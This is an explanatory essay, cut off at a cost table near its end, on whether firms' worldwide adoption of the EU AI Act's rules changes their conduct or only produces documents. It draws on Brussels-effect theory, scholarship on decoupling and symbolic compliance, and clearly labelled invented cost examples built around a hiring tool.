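# Does Worldwide Adoption of the Strictest AI Rules Make Firms Safer, or Only Produce Paperwork?

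## What convergence on the strictest AI rules means, and what would count as safer

A company that sells artificial intelligence in thirty countries may face thirty sets of rules. It can build a separate version for each market, or it can follow the strictest rules it faces everywhere. The second option appeals to people who worry about the risks of AI, because one strict legislature could then protect users in countries whose own governments have done nothing. But an old complaint about regulation may also apply here, that firms respond to a new law by writing documents and otherwise carry on as before.

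The strict rules usually come from the European Union (EU), and their spread beyond its borders is called the Brussels effect, a term the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The idea extends an older one about the United States, the California effect. California has a large market and tends to set strict consumer and environmental rules. Manufacturers must meet those rules to sell there, and once they have set up production to do so, they often find it cheapest to use the same standard for the other states.

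### The Brussels effect and the law's own reach

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, distinguishes de facto and de jure forms of the effect. In the de facto form, the EU regulates only its own market and foreign governments do nothing. A multinational firm changes its product to stay in the EU market, then sells the changed product elsewhere because one standard costs less to run than several. In the de jure form, foreign governments write EU-style rules into their own law. De facto adoption can lead to de jure adoption, because exporters that have already paid to meet EU rules lobby at home for the same rules so that rivals who sell only at home must pay too. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) also mentions that EU rules are detailed and come in many languages, which makes them easy for less experienced agencies to copy.

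Neither form needs a treaty or a threat of sanctions. According to Bradford, many firms would prefer a different rule to the EU's, but they adjust because losing the European market would cost them more. Their adoption is voluntary only in the sense that no law makes them use the European version in Ohio or Jakarta.

The Brussels effect is different from extraterritorial scope, where a law binds firms located abroad. The EU's AI Act has such scope. Its *Article 2*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, covers any provider that places an AI system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) if anyone uses the system's output in the EU. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score that a company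 generates in Lagos and a European lender relies on. If the Act covers that score and the Lagos company tests and documents its system accordingly, the company is obeying a law that binds it. The Brussels effect begins only when the company gives its Nigerian customers the same version.

Many writers blur this distinction. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of supranational AI rules, links the Act's extraterritorial application to the phrase "Brussels effect". In *EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf complains that people use the phrase loosely and lists four things it covers: extraterritorial application, copying by other legislatures, voluntary adoption by companies, and the entry of EU rules into international agreements and technical standards. Of these, only voluntary adoption is direct evidence of what firms do when nobody compels them.

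Contracts make the line harder to draw in practice. Okoro and Radeljić point out that a supplier outside the Act's reach may still meet its requirements because a European customer has put them into a procurement questionnaire or an audit clause. No regulator could fine that supplier under the Act, but it is still meeting one customer's request rather than choosing the strictest rule for its whole business.

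### The GDPR and the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, location or online identifier. It too binds companies outside the EU when their actions have effects inside it. It is the standard example of both forms of the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) credits it with changes to products in several countries outside the EU, and notes that California and China have since passed laws with similar protections. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes US technology firms that first worried about the GDPR's costs and then lobbied Congress to use it as a template. The GDPR's age gives it an advantage over AI law for studying firms' behaviour, because researchers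 have had eight years to measure how firms responded.

The AI Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for purposes it lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring or credit. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, maintain the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. The Act imposes no duties on other AI systems, which made up an estimated 85 per cent of the total at the time of the original proposal, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

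General-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind ChatGPT, have their own chapter in the AI Act. Providers of the most capable ones, classed as models "with systemic risk", have extra duties. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, enforces this chapter, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they meet the Act. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, states that such codes give no presumption of conformity. A firm that follows an official harmonised standard does get that presumption, which means a regulator must start by assuming that the firm complies.

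### What applies when

The same amendment moved several dates. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the date for older models, which comes from the Commission's FAQ.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
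| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the bans; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
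| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots |

Stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the amendment entered into force six days earlier, on 27 July. The legislators' main reason was that firms had no technical standards to work from. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, and had published only one standard by the time of the update, on quality management.

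The delay limits what anyone can know now. Anything a hiring-software vendor does about the AI Act's high-risk rules in 2026 is preparation for a duty that does not yet bind it. Even after the rules apply, a vendor that lawfully put a system on the EU market beforehand may keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, have had duties for sixteen months, and the AI Office has had the power to enforce them for the last four. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that this power includes demanding documents, obtaining access to a model to evaluate it, ordering corrections and imposing fines.

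### Strictest in what sense?

A law can be strict in at least three ways: in its text, in its enforcement or in its effect on products. People tend to call EU law "the strictest" without distinguishing among these, but the same law may not rank first on all three.

Even the EU's written rules are not the strictest in every area. Siegmann and Anderljung require only that EU rules be stricter than other countries' on some dimensions, because otherwise firms would have nothing to carry abroad. They observed in 2022 that China had regulated recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next, sooner and more stringently than the EU was likely to. Firms also don't always adopt the strictest rules. China has stricter rules on online speech than the EU, but global technology companies have not adopted them. Bradford attributes this to the values that customers would then associate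 with the company.

Ranking AI rules by how they are enforced gives another order of strictness. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the single contact point through which others could reach their AI regulators. By March 2026, 高 reports, eight of the twenty-seven had notified the Commission of one. Firms could reasonably disagree about how strict the Act is, depending on whether they judge it by its text or by the number of inspectors.

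The length of a rule is a poor guide to how much it changes products. The new ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent takes up little of the Act, but a provider whose image generator foreseeably makes such images, and lacks adequate safeguards against it, must change the generator or withdraw it from the EU. The much longer rules on record-keeping may leave a product unchanged.

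### Four levels of compliance in one hiring tool

"Safer" also needs a careful definition. Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into two piles, interview and reject. The Commission lists CV-sorting software among its examples of high-risk AI, but this case and its numbers are invented. An employer runs 1,000 applications through the software. Of these, 200 come from people who meet the employer's requirements, and the software rejects 40 of those 200.

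Compliance with the law can exist at four levels here, which are documents, procedures, conduct and outcomes. The software company's document is a risk file, which records that the tool underrates people with gaps in their careers and gives human review as the remedy. The employer's procedure is an instruction to recruiters to read every application in the reject pile before any letter goes out. Conduct is what the firm and its product do. The recruiters may read the applications, or they may select all and click "approve". The outcome is the number of suitable people who get a rejection letter. With the same risk file and the same instruction, that number is 15 if the recruiters read the pile and rescue 25 of the 40, and 40 if they click through.

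Paper compliance means that a firm has the required documents but behaves as it would have without the rule. The term describes the difference the rule made, not how safe the firm is. An employer whose recruiters have always read the rejected applications, and who now also keeps a file about it, is a case of paper compliance even though it treated applicants well all along. Another employer may have improved a great deal under the rule and still be careless.

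A change in conduct doesn't always improve outcomes, and outcomes can also improve for other reasons. If recruiters read every application carefully but share the software's bias against career gaps, their conduct has changed but the 40 have gained nothing. Or the 40 may fall to 10 because the software company retrained its model to please customers, with no law involved.

Evidence gets harder to find as we move from documents to procedures, conduct and outcomes. Anyone can collect published documents, but studying procedures usually requires interviews or internal records, and studying conduct requires logs, tests or outside measurements. Outcomes are the hardest to study. For example, an employer rarely learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. This makes it tempting to treat the number of documents as a measure of safety.

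Spending figures do not solve the problem. Siegmann and Anderljung divide the cost of regulation into compliance costs, for meeting a requirement, and verification costs, for showing that the firm has met it. The Commission's assessment estimated the two together at 6 to 10 per cent of investment in a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned estimated as much as 17 per cent. A firm could spend either sum almost entirely on verification.

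### Two questions, and what to compare

Whether worldwide adoption of strict rules makes firms safer depends on whether firms extend the rules to places where no law requires it, and whether their conduct changes in those places when they do.

Testing for extension requires comparing what a firm offers in a country without a similar law with what it offers in the EU and with what it offered in that country before. The earlier offering matters because a firm may have had its own reasons for a change. Siegmann and Anderljung raise the same difficulty about governments, whose laws may resemble the EU's because they copied it or because they faced the same problem. They call the alternative to extension differentiation. Online, firms often differentiate by geofencing, which means giving users different versions of a product depending on their country. Firms can also extend one level and not another.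 The hiring-software company might issue a single risk file worldwide but give only its European customers the screen that makes a recruiter open each application.

The question about conduct requires comparing what the firm does under the rule with what it would have done without it. Comparing Europe with everywhere else can't answer that question when the firm extends the rules fully. Suppose the software company applies EU rules worldwide, and wrongful rejections fall from 40 to 15 both in Germany and in a country with no AI law. The gap between the two countries is zero, but it would also be zero if the rules had produced only paperwork and the figure had stayed at 40 in both. A large gap suggests that the rule changed conduct in Europe and that the firm did not extend the change elsewhere.

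The remaining options are to compare firms over time, or with similar firms that have no European business. Neither comparison isolates the law's effect. AI products change so fast that a before-and-after difference may have little to do with any law, and firms that stay out of Europe tend to differ from those that sell there in size and in many other ways. Comparing firms that extend the rules with firms that geofence can also mislead. Some companies, as Bradford notes, adopt high standards as a signal to their customers, and a company that wants to be known for its care may have been careful before the law arrived.

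## Theory of when a firm applies one country's rules everywhere

A firm that sells in the EU has already paid to meet EU rules there. Whether it sells the same version in other countries depends mainly on whether selling one version is more profitable than selling two. Most writing on this choice predates the AI Act's main duties and is based on reasoning about firms' incentives. It contains no observations of documents, procedures, conduct or outcomes, so its predictions still need to be checked.

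### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

Bradford lists five conditions that must all hold for the Brussels effect to occur. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the regulatory capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must have an inelastic target, one that can't move away to escape them. Production must also be non-divisible, which means that firms find it in their interest to work the same way in all their markets.

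The EU meets the condition on market size. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at no less than 15 per cent in 2022. They based this on three rough indicators: Europe's share of AI spending (about 20 per cent, or $17 billion of $85 billion in 2021), the EU's share of the software market (22 per cent) and its share of world output (15 per cent). Few global firms would give up a market of that size. But these figures also imply that about four-fifths of sales are outside Europe, and the larger that outside market is, the more easily a firm can recover the cost of making a separate version for it instead of applying EU rules everywhere.

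Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The EU has decades of experience with product safety law, on which it modelled the AI Act, but The Good Lobby, an advocacy group, notes that some of the infrastructure the Act needs is unfinished. Weak enforcement in Europe would also matter elsewhere, because a firm that can ignore a rule inside the EU may never build a compliant version to sell abroad.

The EU's will to keep its rules strict is also in question. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law forum, argues that this summer's postponement of the high-risk rules only gave Brussels more time, though it praises the new ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images for closing a real gap. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, warns that US pressure could push the EU into larger changes. A firm deciding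 in 2026 whether to rebuild a hiring tool has to guess whether the rules set for December 2027 will change before then.

Consumers are an inelastic target because they won't move to another country for a better chatbot. A company can't escape the Act by relocating either, because the Act also reaches companies abroad. But it can launch in Europe late or not at all, and it can sometimes avoid a strict category while still operating there. Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that a provider whose system falls in a high-risk area may declare, within criteria the Act sets, that the system poses no high risk, without needing an authority's approval. Providers of general-purpose models have much less discretion, because a threshold of computing power used in training, or a decision by the Commission, determines whether a model counts as one with systemic risk.

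Bradford treats non-divisibility as the most important condition in the analysis because it explains why the same firm follows one rule worldwide and another only in Europe. Bradford distinguishes legal, technical and economic causes. A global merger is legally indivisible, since two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. A service is technically indivisible if the firm can't separate its users by market. Production is economically indivisible if the firm could make two versions but would lose too much by giving up economies of scale.

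Legal indivisibility hardly arises for AI, because a company may lawfully sell different chatbots in France and Brazil. The other two kinds depend on the stage at which the versions split, or "fork" in Siegmann and Anderljung's term. A developer typically collects data, trains a model on it, fine-tunes the model (trains it a little more for a particular use) and then builds an interface. If a rule requires different training data, the fork comes early and the firm must maintain two systems from then on. If it requires a notice on the screen, the fork comes late and costs little. Tesla made a late fork when Europe revised its driver-assistance rules in 2018, cutting back Autopilot there with a software update and leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. Websites can also vary their privacy protections by location, and researchers have measured how often they do.

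### A model with invented numbers

Siegmann and Anderljung express the choice as a comparison of profits outside the EU, which simplifies to a comparison of two yearly costs. Let C be the yearly cost of applying the rule to sales outside the EU, including lost revenue and extra staff. Let F be the yearly cost of keeping two versions, including any second round of training, testing and paperwork. The firm extends the rule if C is less than F. Neither includes the cost of creating the EU version, which the firm has already paid.

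Suppose an AI company sells €20 million a year in the EU and €80 million elsewhere. All the figures below are invented.

| EU duty | C: cost of extending it | F: cost of two versions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a risk file on each model | €10,000, for translation and queries | €60,000, for a second set of files | Extend |
| Switch off a popular feature | €4 million, or 5% of outside sales | €300,000, for location checks and extra tests | Keep to the EU |
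| Remove some training data | €800,000, or 1% of outside sales | €6 million, for a second model | Extend |

The stage at which a company makes a change can matter more than the change's cost. Dividing F by outside sales gives the share of those sales the company could lose before it would prefer to keep two versions. That share is about 0.4 per cent for the feature and 7.5 per cent for the training data. The company would therefore geofence the feature if removing it everywhere lost 1 per cent of outside sales, but it would accept a 5 per cent loss from a training change rather than maintain two models.

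The model therefore predicts that firms will apply documents and training-stage changes everywhere, but costly product-level restrictions only where they are required. Procedures can fall into either group, depending on how much their cost grows with the number of users. A study for the Commission, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm that has built one for Europe can use it for other markets at little extra cost. The cost of human review rises with each added market, because a firm with five times as many users needs about five times as many reviewers.

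If the prediction is right, worldwide adoption would produce more than paperwork, because a model trained on different data behaves differently everywhere. But the restrictions that cost a firm the most revenue often change what users can do with its product, and the firm would apply those only in Europe. The documents it uses worldwide may also contain little. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that, of 1,394 pages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that mention the AI Act, 1,128 mostly state who is responsible for compliance, not how anyone achieves it.

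Scale is one of several things that can upset the prediction. If the same company sold €800 million outside the EU, the 1 per cent loss from the training change would come to €8 million, more than the €6 million cost of a second model, so it would build the second model. Very large firms thus have more reason to build separate models than small ones, unless their training costs grow as fast as their sales. Training costs may well grow that fast. Siegmann and Anderljung reported in 2022 that the computing power used to train leading models had been doubling roughly every six months since about 2010.

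A firm can also often choose the stage of development at which it splits its product into separate versions. If fine-tuning or an output filter would satisfy the rule, the firm no longer needs a second training run, and F might fall from €6 million to a few hundred thousand euros. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, how far such late adjustments can shape a model's behaviour is largely an empirical question. The possibility of complying late is the weakest point in the prediction about training, because a firm that loses money from a rule has a strong incentive to find a way to do so.

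Reputation has the opposite effect. If foreign customers take EU compliance as a sign of quality, extending a rule may raise sales and make C negative. Customers may also punish a double standard, as European consumer groups did when they criticised Nestlé for following lower standards in its factories in some developing countries. A company also loses fewer customers to products made under looser rules if its competitors extend the rule too, which is easier to arrange in an industry with few firms. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that this may explain why Google and Facebook both applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide.

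Legal risk could discourage firms from applying even the documentation rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that if a firm records a fault in its European product, an American court might conclude that the firm had good reason to suspect the same fault in its American product. Some firms might therefore separate both their products and their risk teams. In the example, the firm would keep its risk file in Europe if the expected legal cost exceeded €50,000 a year.

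### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast on the Commission's draft of April 2021, but the forecast was specific enough to compare with later events. The table shows whether they expected firms to extend each set of rules beyond the EU.

| System or rule | Forecast in 2022 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | Makers of medical devices, for example, tend to sell one product worldwide |
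| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Splitting is expensive if compliance affects training |
| Hiring and worker-management software | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as quality |
| Biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Sellers need to win trust for contentious uses |
| Credit scoring, infrastructure, education, policing | Unlikely | Markets are regional or the customers are governments |
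| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some | Extending is cheap, but so is splitting |
| Bans | Mostly unlikely | Firms can simply withdraw the product from the EU |

They thought the duties on high-risk systems covering documentation, risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were reasonably likely to spread. They expected rules on data quality to spread as well, since these apply early in development, unless regulators read them as requiring European data. The draft required data to reflect the geographical setting in which a system would operate. On a strict reading, that would force firms to train separate models, which would keep the data rules from spreading.

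Most of this forecast cannot be checked yet because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The parts that can be checked cover general-purpose models, the bans and the notices, though Verfassungsblog reports that the summer's amendment deferred part of the transparency rules for systems already on the market. The forecast for general-purpose models partly depended on whether the final Act would cover them, which it does. Words such as "plausible" and "perhaps" also make the forecast hard to prove wrong. It would clearly fail if device makers made separate versions of their products for the EU, or if credit-scoring firms adopted EU rules around the world.

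### The doubters

Alex Engler was less confident in *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), a report for the American think tank Brookings. Engler separates platforms from local software. LinkedIn recommends job candidates using data from its whole network, so it would struggle to isolate a European model. A developer that screens CVs for individual employers already builds different models for different jobs and languages, and code is much easier to vary than a factory line, where a second conveyor belt is expensive. Engler therefore expects such a developer to follow the Act only where it applies. It might keep logs everywhere, since logging costs little once the code is written, but skip careful data cleaning, testing and human oversight where no regulator could check.

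Engler's argument is mostly consistent with the extend-or-split model. The main difference is how many AI products Engler expects to be cheap to split. The best reply is Almada and Radu's observation that most providers start from components or fully trained models supplied by a few large companies. A tool for screening job applicants in Nairobi and one in Munich may therefore share a general-purpose model, and a change to its training would reach both. But sharing a model would spread only changes to the model itself, not requirements on how people use it, such as having a recruiter in Nairobi read the rejected applications.

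Engler thought most websites would show everyone a notice that a chatbot is an AI system, because the notice is trivial to add. Phone apps might not, because companies already make separate versions of them for different countries. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this disclosure duty to spread less widely than Engler did.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, challenges the view that the EU sets the world's rules. Crum prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. Customers can often replace one AI model with another, because they aren't tied to it by a network of other users as they are to a social platform. Crum therefore expects many suppliers and regards AI applications as "far from non-divisible". Crum also argues that the EU's AI Act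 gives other governments little that is definite to copy, because it is largely procedural and leaves much of its content to standards bodies, codes of practice and firms' own assessments.

Crum is persuasive about applications but less so about the models underneath them, because a second training run can be very expensive. Crum also argues that the Act is mostly procedure. A legislature that wants a finished rulebook may therefore find it hard to copy, but a firm can use a risk-management process designed for Europe in other countries at little cost. If Crum is right, firms should find much of the Act easy to extend, though doing so may change their products little.

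Few other governments have copied the Act. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, found two Peruvian laws that echo it and similar bills in Canada and Brazil that were stalled at the time. South Korea's law of December 2024 uses the EU's language of risk and transparency, but it requires no third-party audit and caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia chose lighter approaches. Bologa attributes the lack of imitators partly to the Act's complexity and the costs it imposes before launch.

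This evidence concerns the de jure effect, and firms can extend rules that no other government has copied. Bologa accepts that the Act could regain influence if a few technology giants decide it is cheaper to build once to EU specifications, because their suppliers would then have to meet the same requirements. The lack of copies still affects firms' choices, because a firm that makes a second, looser version can sell it almost everywhere. Each new country that adopts EU-style rules shrinks the market for that version and leaves less to gain from making it.

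Almada and Radu think firms will probably apply parts of the EU's AI Act abroad, but doubt that this would be good. The EU wrote the Act as a product safety law because of its powers over the single market. Such laws measure a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. That works for a machine that may injure its operator, but works badly for damage to democracy or fundamental rights, and for practices whose small harms add up to large ones. Providers must also translate vague legal requirements into software, and may settle on a convenient reading. If buyers around the world then take conformity with the Act as proof that a system respects people's rights, Almada and Radu fear that developers will neglect whatever the Act leaves out.

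How serious this is depends on what the exported rules replace. Suppose a bank in a country with no AI law gets a better-tested credit-scoring system because its supplier tests it for Europe. The gaps in the Act leave the bank's customers no worse off. But the customers lose if their legislature had planned to give them a right to contest their scores and drops the plan because the supplier already meets EU rules. Almada and Radu note that most other governments are not bound by the limits on the EU's powers and could add such rights, although some lack the technical staff to write their own rules.

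## Theory of when rules change conduct and when they yield only documents

If a firm responds to a European rule only by producing documents, extending the rule to other countries gives users there only the same documents. Since the 1970s, sociologists and accounting scholars have tried to explain why organisations respond to outside demands in this way, mostly by studying schools, hospitals and employers. Scholars of food and chemical safety have explained how a duty to write plans can nevertheless change what firms do. Almost none of this work concerns AI, but it offers predictions that evidence about AI firms could test.

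### Decoupling

Organisations often break their own rules, yet they keep adding policies, offices and procedures. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, attribute this to how outsiders view such structures. Once courts, investors and the public regard a safety department as the mark of a responsible company, a company without one looks negligent. No Smoking signs protect a building's owner from accusations of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Companies commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, because the forecasts reassure investors and let managers show, if the plan fails, that they were prudent.

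These structures often fit the work badly because general rules don't suit every case and different outsiders make contradictory demands. An organisation that enforced every rule would work poorly, and one that inspected itself closely would create a record of its own failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore resort to "decoupling", keeping the structure while letting the work go on separately. Managers delegate to professionals, set vague goals and avoid data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies go along with this by taking the structure at face value.

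In the hiring example, recruiters may approve the whole reject pile unread because they have other targets to meet. Their manager doesn't count how many applications anyone opened, because the number would be embarrassing. None of them planned to evade the law. Meyer and Rowan stress that such arrangements are not fraudulent, and that staff often work hard behind the formal structure to get good results. A decoupled firm may therefore be safe or unsafe, and an outsider can't tell which from its documents.

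### How courts came to accept firms' structures as proof

Decoupling is easier to sustain because courts and regulators often don't look past the formal structure. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016), a sociologist's study of American employers, explains why. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work but leaves open what an employer must do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Lawyers assured them that these measures would protect against lawsuits, and other employers copied them. In time, judges began to treat the existence of these measures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

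Edelman uses "symbolic compliance" to mean answering a law with structures that signal attention to it, whether or not they reduce discrimination. Courts eventually judge employers by a definition of compliance that employers devised. According to Edelman, this is more likely when the law is ambiguous, when nobody has a clear measure of outcomes, and when intermediaries such as lawyers interpret the law for firms.

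In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the part of the theory about judges on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, which meant that a judge treated a policy or procedure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate. Deference increased over the period and was most likely when the employees suing had little power and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent.

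*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found in the same data that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. It describes a case from 2000 in which a woman who accused her supervisor of harassment had not first used her employer's complaint procedure. The procedure required her to complain to that same supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both flaws but observed that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

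These opinions show how judges reason about documents and procedures, but they contain no independent measure of discrimination inside the firms. Judges may also have more reason to mention an employer's policies when its case is strong, and controlling for the court, the type of claim and the judge's politics may not remove that difference. The data support the claim that formal structures help employers in court, but they are weaker evidence that the structures left conduct unchanged.

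Some structures do seem to work. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which hiring and promotion targets that employers were accountable for brought more women and minorities into management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little for them. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that managers' reshaping of the law is not always harmful. Another essay on the book, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective.

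No statute told the judges in Edelman's account to make this inference, but under the AI Act, a system that meets harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. How much this matters depends on the standard. A standard that limits how often a product may fail ties the presumption to conduct, while a quality management standard mainly concerns how a firm organises itself.

### Auditing the system of control

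Inspectors also have practical reasons to look at structures. In the pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* (1994), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to public services. Auditors can't recheck every invoice in a large company, so they examine the company's own system for catching false invoices and test a sample. Power called this "the control of control". In a hospital, the same method leads auditors to check whether managers monitor the quality of care, and they may never look at the care itself.

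Staff at an organisation under such audits learn to record their work in forms that an auditor can follow, and work that leaves no record is valued less. A hiring-software company could pass by showing a bias-testing procedure, signed each quarter, even if the tests missed its tool's bias against applicants with career gaps. An auditor who ran a thousand applications through the tool might find that bias in an afternoon.

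In an article for The Independent, Power accepted that demanding audits are often needed, because weak oversight of business and the public sector invites fraud and waste. But Power complained that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones.

Goodhart's law describes a related problem with any indicator a regulator uses. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point, writing that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

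In an invented example, 40 of 100 software vendors test their products carefully. Twenty vendors voluntarily keep a risk file, and 18 of them are careful, so a buyer who chooses a vendor with a file gets a careful one 90 per cent of the time. If a law then requires all 100 to keep a file, that figure drops to 40 per cent, although no vendor has become more or less careful. Conduct gets worse only if vendors cut their testing to fund the files.

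This also weakens the reputational reason for extending EU rules abroad, because foreign customers learn less from EU compliance once careless firms can show the same documents.

### When rules about planning work

Management-based regulation requires firms to plan and document how they control a risk, but does not specify the result. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare it with rules that prescribe a technology or a result. Prescribing a technology works when firms resemble one another and change slowly, while prescribing a result works when the regulator can measure it cheaply. Management-based regulation suits risks for which neither condition holds and firms know more about their own operations than the regulator does.

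Much of AI fits that description. A hiring tool and a surgical robot need different safeguards, both may change within months, and many of their harms are hard to count. Other kinds of rules might therefore have worked worse than the AI Act's documentation requirements, so the Act's reliance on documentation doesn't prove that its drafters were content with paperwork. But regulators can measure some results easily. For example, they could give a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in whether they show a career gap, and compare its decisions. Where such tests exist, Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning supports a rule about the result.

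A duty to plan can change conduct by making firms look for hazards. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that a review of its processes will reveal a change worth $1 million. The review is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so if it costs $150,000 (a figure added here) the firm won't do it. If the law requires the review, one firm in ten finds the change and makes it for its own benefit, so the regulator has to enforce only the planning.

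Massachusetts applied this logic in a law on toxic chemicals, which required firms to plan how to use less of them but did not require firms to follow the plans. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they identified. The state also reported that the use of toxic chemicals fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and attributed part of the fall to the law. However, the survey relied on firms' own reports, and other New England states without such a law also cut toxic emissions by more than the national average.

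Many safeguards cost a firm more than they bring in. Coglianese and Lazer think firms most often have too little reason either to plan or to carry out their plans, so the regulator must enforce both. If the regulator only makes firms carry out their plans, it can discourage them from looking for hazards. Suppose the firm in the example also sees a 10 per cent chance that a review would find a hazard the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. The expected value of a review is then minus $100,000, before counting the cost of the review itself, so the firm is better off not doing one.

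American food safety rules show how hard it is to enforce both. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Starting in the late 1990s, food processors had to identify hazards at every stage, set limits at the points where they could control them, and record whether they kept to those limits. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector could review only paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge the processors' plans. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

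Even so, the department's samples showed Salmonella falling by roughly 10 to 60 per cent from earlier levels, depending on the type of meat. This is the opposite of paper compliance, since the documents were poor but the measured outcome improved. However, the figures only compare levels before and after, and the department had also begun testing meat against limits for Salmonella, which may have reduced contamination more than the plans did.

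Documents can also give safety staff more power inside a firm. Meyer and Rowan, whose theory is mostly about empty structures, note that a unit gains internal power when it scores well on measures outsiders value. An engineer who can tell managers that a release without a signed risk assessment would break the law has a stronger argument than personal judgement alone. That argument helps little if managers can overrule the engineer without consequences. Krieger and colleagues describe equal-opportunity officers who had no real authority to change how their employers behaved.

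A company's files can later become evidence in court. If it recorded a fault and did nothing, it will struggle to plead ignorance, so it has a reason to fix the fault but also a reason not to record it. Coglianese and Lazer point out that inspectors are least able to spot the hazards that only the firm understands, which are the ones a planning rule is supposed to uncover. American authorities addressed a similar problem by assuring firms that they would generally not use environmental audits against them. That encourages firms to record faults candidly but removes some of the pressure to fix them.

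Supporters of these rules make limited claims for them. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the approach can produce good results, but that these are probably not large or reliable enough to make it the main way to protect the environment.

### An inspection model with invented numbers

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that faces one expected penalty for failing to plan and another for failing to carry out its plan. A simpler version shows the effect of different inspections. An employer that uses CV-sorting software must keep a risk file on it and pay people to read the applications it rejects. The file costs €50,000 a year and the reading costs €400,000. The fine is €500,000 for a missing file and €5 million for leaving the applications unread. Inspectors always notice a violation if they check for it.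 The table gives the employer's expected yearly cost, including fines.

| Chance of each check per year | No file, no readers | File only | File and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 30%, conduct 2% | €250,000 | €150,000 | €450,000 |
| File 100%, conduct 2% | €600,000 | €150,000 | €450,000 |
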